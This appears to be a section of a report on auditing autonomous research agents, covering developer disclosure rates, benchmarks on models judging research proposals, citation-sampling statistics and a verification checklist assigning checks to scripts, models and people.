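Under one definition, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers, using only the report, the recorded links and the sources, can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. Few agents could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because they can write a report faster than a person can check it. It is more useful to compare the time a person needs to check the report with the time they would need to do the research from scratch.

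### What developers disclose

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) examines what outsiders can inspect in 24 research systems. Each system carries out at least one stage of research, and most of them work on AI and other computational subjects.

| What the developers disclosed | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run | 38% |
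| Any method of checking that a result is new | 38% |

These shares correspond to 20, 9 and 9 systems. Outsiders can therefore often run the software, but they usually can't reconstruct how it produced a particular published result. The survey describes the shares as approximate, partly because a second coder agreed with the first less often about novelty checks than about released files.

The survey's reporting checklist is for reviewers of such systems. Each entry names something developers should disclose, the failure it helps to expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. The checklist is based on the items the survey looked for in the 24 systems, which also included the points at which people intervened and how the developers chose which results to publish. That last item is easy to forget with research reports. If a user ran the insurance task five times and kept the most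 convincing report, a reader should know there were four others.

Nine of the systems were said to run the whole cycle of research and evaluation without a person. In seven, evaluation meant mechanically rerunning the experiments, and in one it relied on the developers' word. Only one of the nine checked its results against the outside world, and it predates language-model agents.

The survey ranks kinds of verification in eight tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. The bottom three tiers contain human judgement, weak signals and the opinions of models. Most of the hard questions about a cited report have to be checked with methods from those bottom tiers. A person is often the best available checker for these questions, but not a very reliable one.

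### Judging quality

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognize good research ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers also found this hard, agreeing on the better proposal only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. Among the revised preferences they held with strong confidence, they agreed 68 percent of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree on these clearer pairs 77 percent of the time.

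The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so that result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also within the range that guessing could produce.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. The test may also underestimate what current models could do with more help. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion, and asked about web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal fitted the question. A model reviewing a report could similarly approve an analysis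 because it is relevant, even though its reasoning is weak.

Models do much better at research decisions when they can see the consequences. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and let them design experiments, look at the results and try again. It measured how much computing the models' experiments needed to match a human expert's best attempt. By that measure, the leading models' efficiency relative to the expert has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The two benchmarks test different skills, but the contrast fits Park and Choi's finding that a judge did well when success was visible and poorly when it wasn't.

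A model's overall judgment of a report is therefore too weak a basis for deciding whether the report is good enough to use, but it can still help find passages that a person should read. If two people disagree about such a passage, the TASTE results suggest that they should discuss it before anyone averages their scores.

### How many citations a person should check

A person rarely has time to check every citation, but a random sample can put an upper limit on how many are wrong. Suppose someone checks 30 randomly chosen citations and finds that the sources support all of them. If a share *p* of the citations were wrong, the probability of 30 good ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample of size *n*, we set this probability to 5 percent:

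$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a check of 30 citations finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit, which here is 10 percent.

The table also applies this to a report with 189 citations, about as many as FS-Researcher produced with GPT-5. The third column takes into account that the checked citations are part of the report and known to be good. The times assume five minutes per citation.

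| Citations checked, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Bad citations that could remain among 189 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16 | 2.5 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Checking 60 citations instead of 30 takes another two and a half hours and halves the upper limit on the rate of bad citations. Checking another 40 after that takes even longer and lowers the limit by only two percentage points. If the person finds one bad citation among the first 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent.

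A much smaller sample is enough to expose a really bad report. If 40 percent of the citations are wrong, the rate FACT measured for FS-Researcher with GPT-5, a random sample of five will include at least one wrong citation 92 percent of the time. This check is worth doing even if the reader has only half an hour.

The calculation works only if a program picks the citations at random after the agent has finished the report. Readers who choose for themselves tend to pick claims that interest them or links that are easy to open. The person checking must also be able to recognize a bad citation. Someone who catches only 80 percent of bad citations can conclude from a clean sample of 30 that the error rate is below about 12 percent, rather than below 9.5 percent.

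A sample of citations can't reveal claims that have none, so it is better to sample from all the claims that need a source and count a missing citation as an error. The person should also check every claim on which the main conclusion depends, because a report with 188 good citations could still have one bad one that made Allianz the winner.

### A model checklist

The checklist below assigns each item to a checker and names the evidence the checker must record, for example in the claim ledger. An answer without that evidence counts as a failure. The scripts should run first, so that no review is wasted on a report that lacks a required section. The software should hold back the report until someone has fixed each fault or disclosed it to the reader. The list as a whole is untested, and developers should adapt it to the faults their agent makes.

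| Item | Checker | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completion** | | |
| 1. Does the list of requirements include everything the user asked for? | A different model that sees only the request and the list | The words in the request behind each requirement |
| 2. Did the agent do the work it claims for each requirement? | A script, then a model for unclear cases | The tool calls and how much text they returned |
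| 3. Does the report disclose what the agent couldn't do? | A model with the trace | Each failed step and the sentence that discloses it |
| **Source coverage** | | |
| 4. Does every requested aspect rest on an opened page from the right period? | A script | The address and date of each page |
| 5. Did the agent find the sources that an expert would expect? | A person lists five in advance, and a script compares | The withheld list and the matches |
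| **Citation traceability** | | |
| 6. Does every claim that needs a source have one that the agent opened? | A model finds the claims, and a script checks the trace | The claim, its citation and the successful fetch |
| 7. Does the cited passage support every part of the claim? | A model in a new session, with the saved source | The passage, word for word, and a verdict on each part |
| 8. Does any saved source contradict the claim, and does the report mention it? | A model that can search the workspace | Both passages and the sentence that mentions the conflict |
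| 9. Is the source a good authority for this claim? | A different model with web search | The publisher and where it got the information |
| **Report structure** | | |
| 10. Does the report have the required parts, length and tables? | A script | Each requirement beside the measured result |
| 11. Do the summary and conclusion match the body and the original criteria? | A different model that can open the files | The sentences compared and the saved criteria |
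| **Final review** | | |
| 12. Are the main conclusions sound and useful? | A person who knows the field | The reasons, and the evidence behind each conclusion |
| 13. How many claims fail in a random sample? | A person | The sample size, the claims drawn and every failure |
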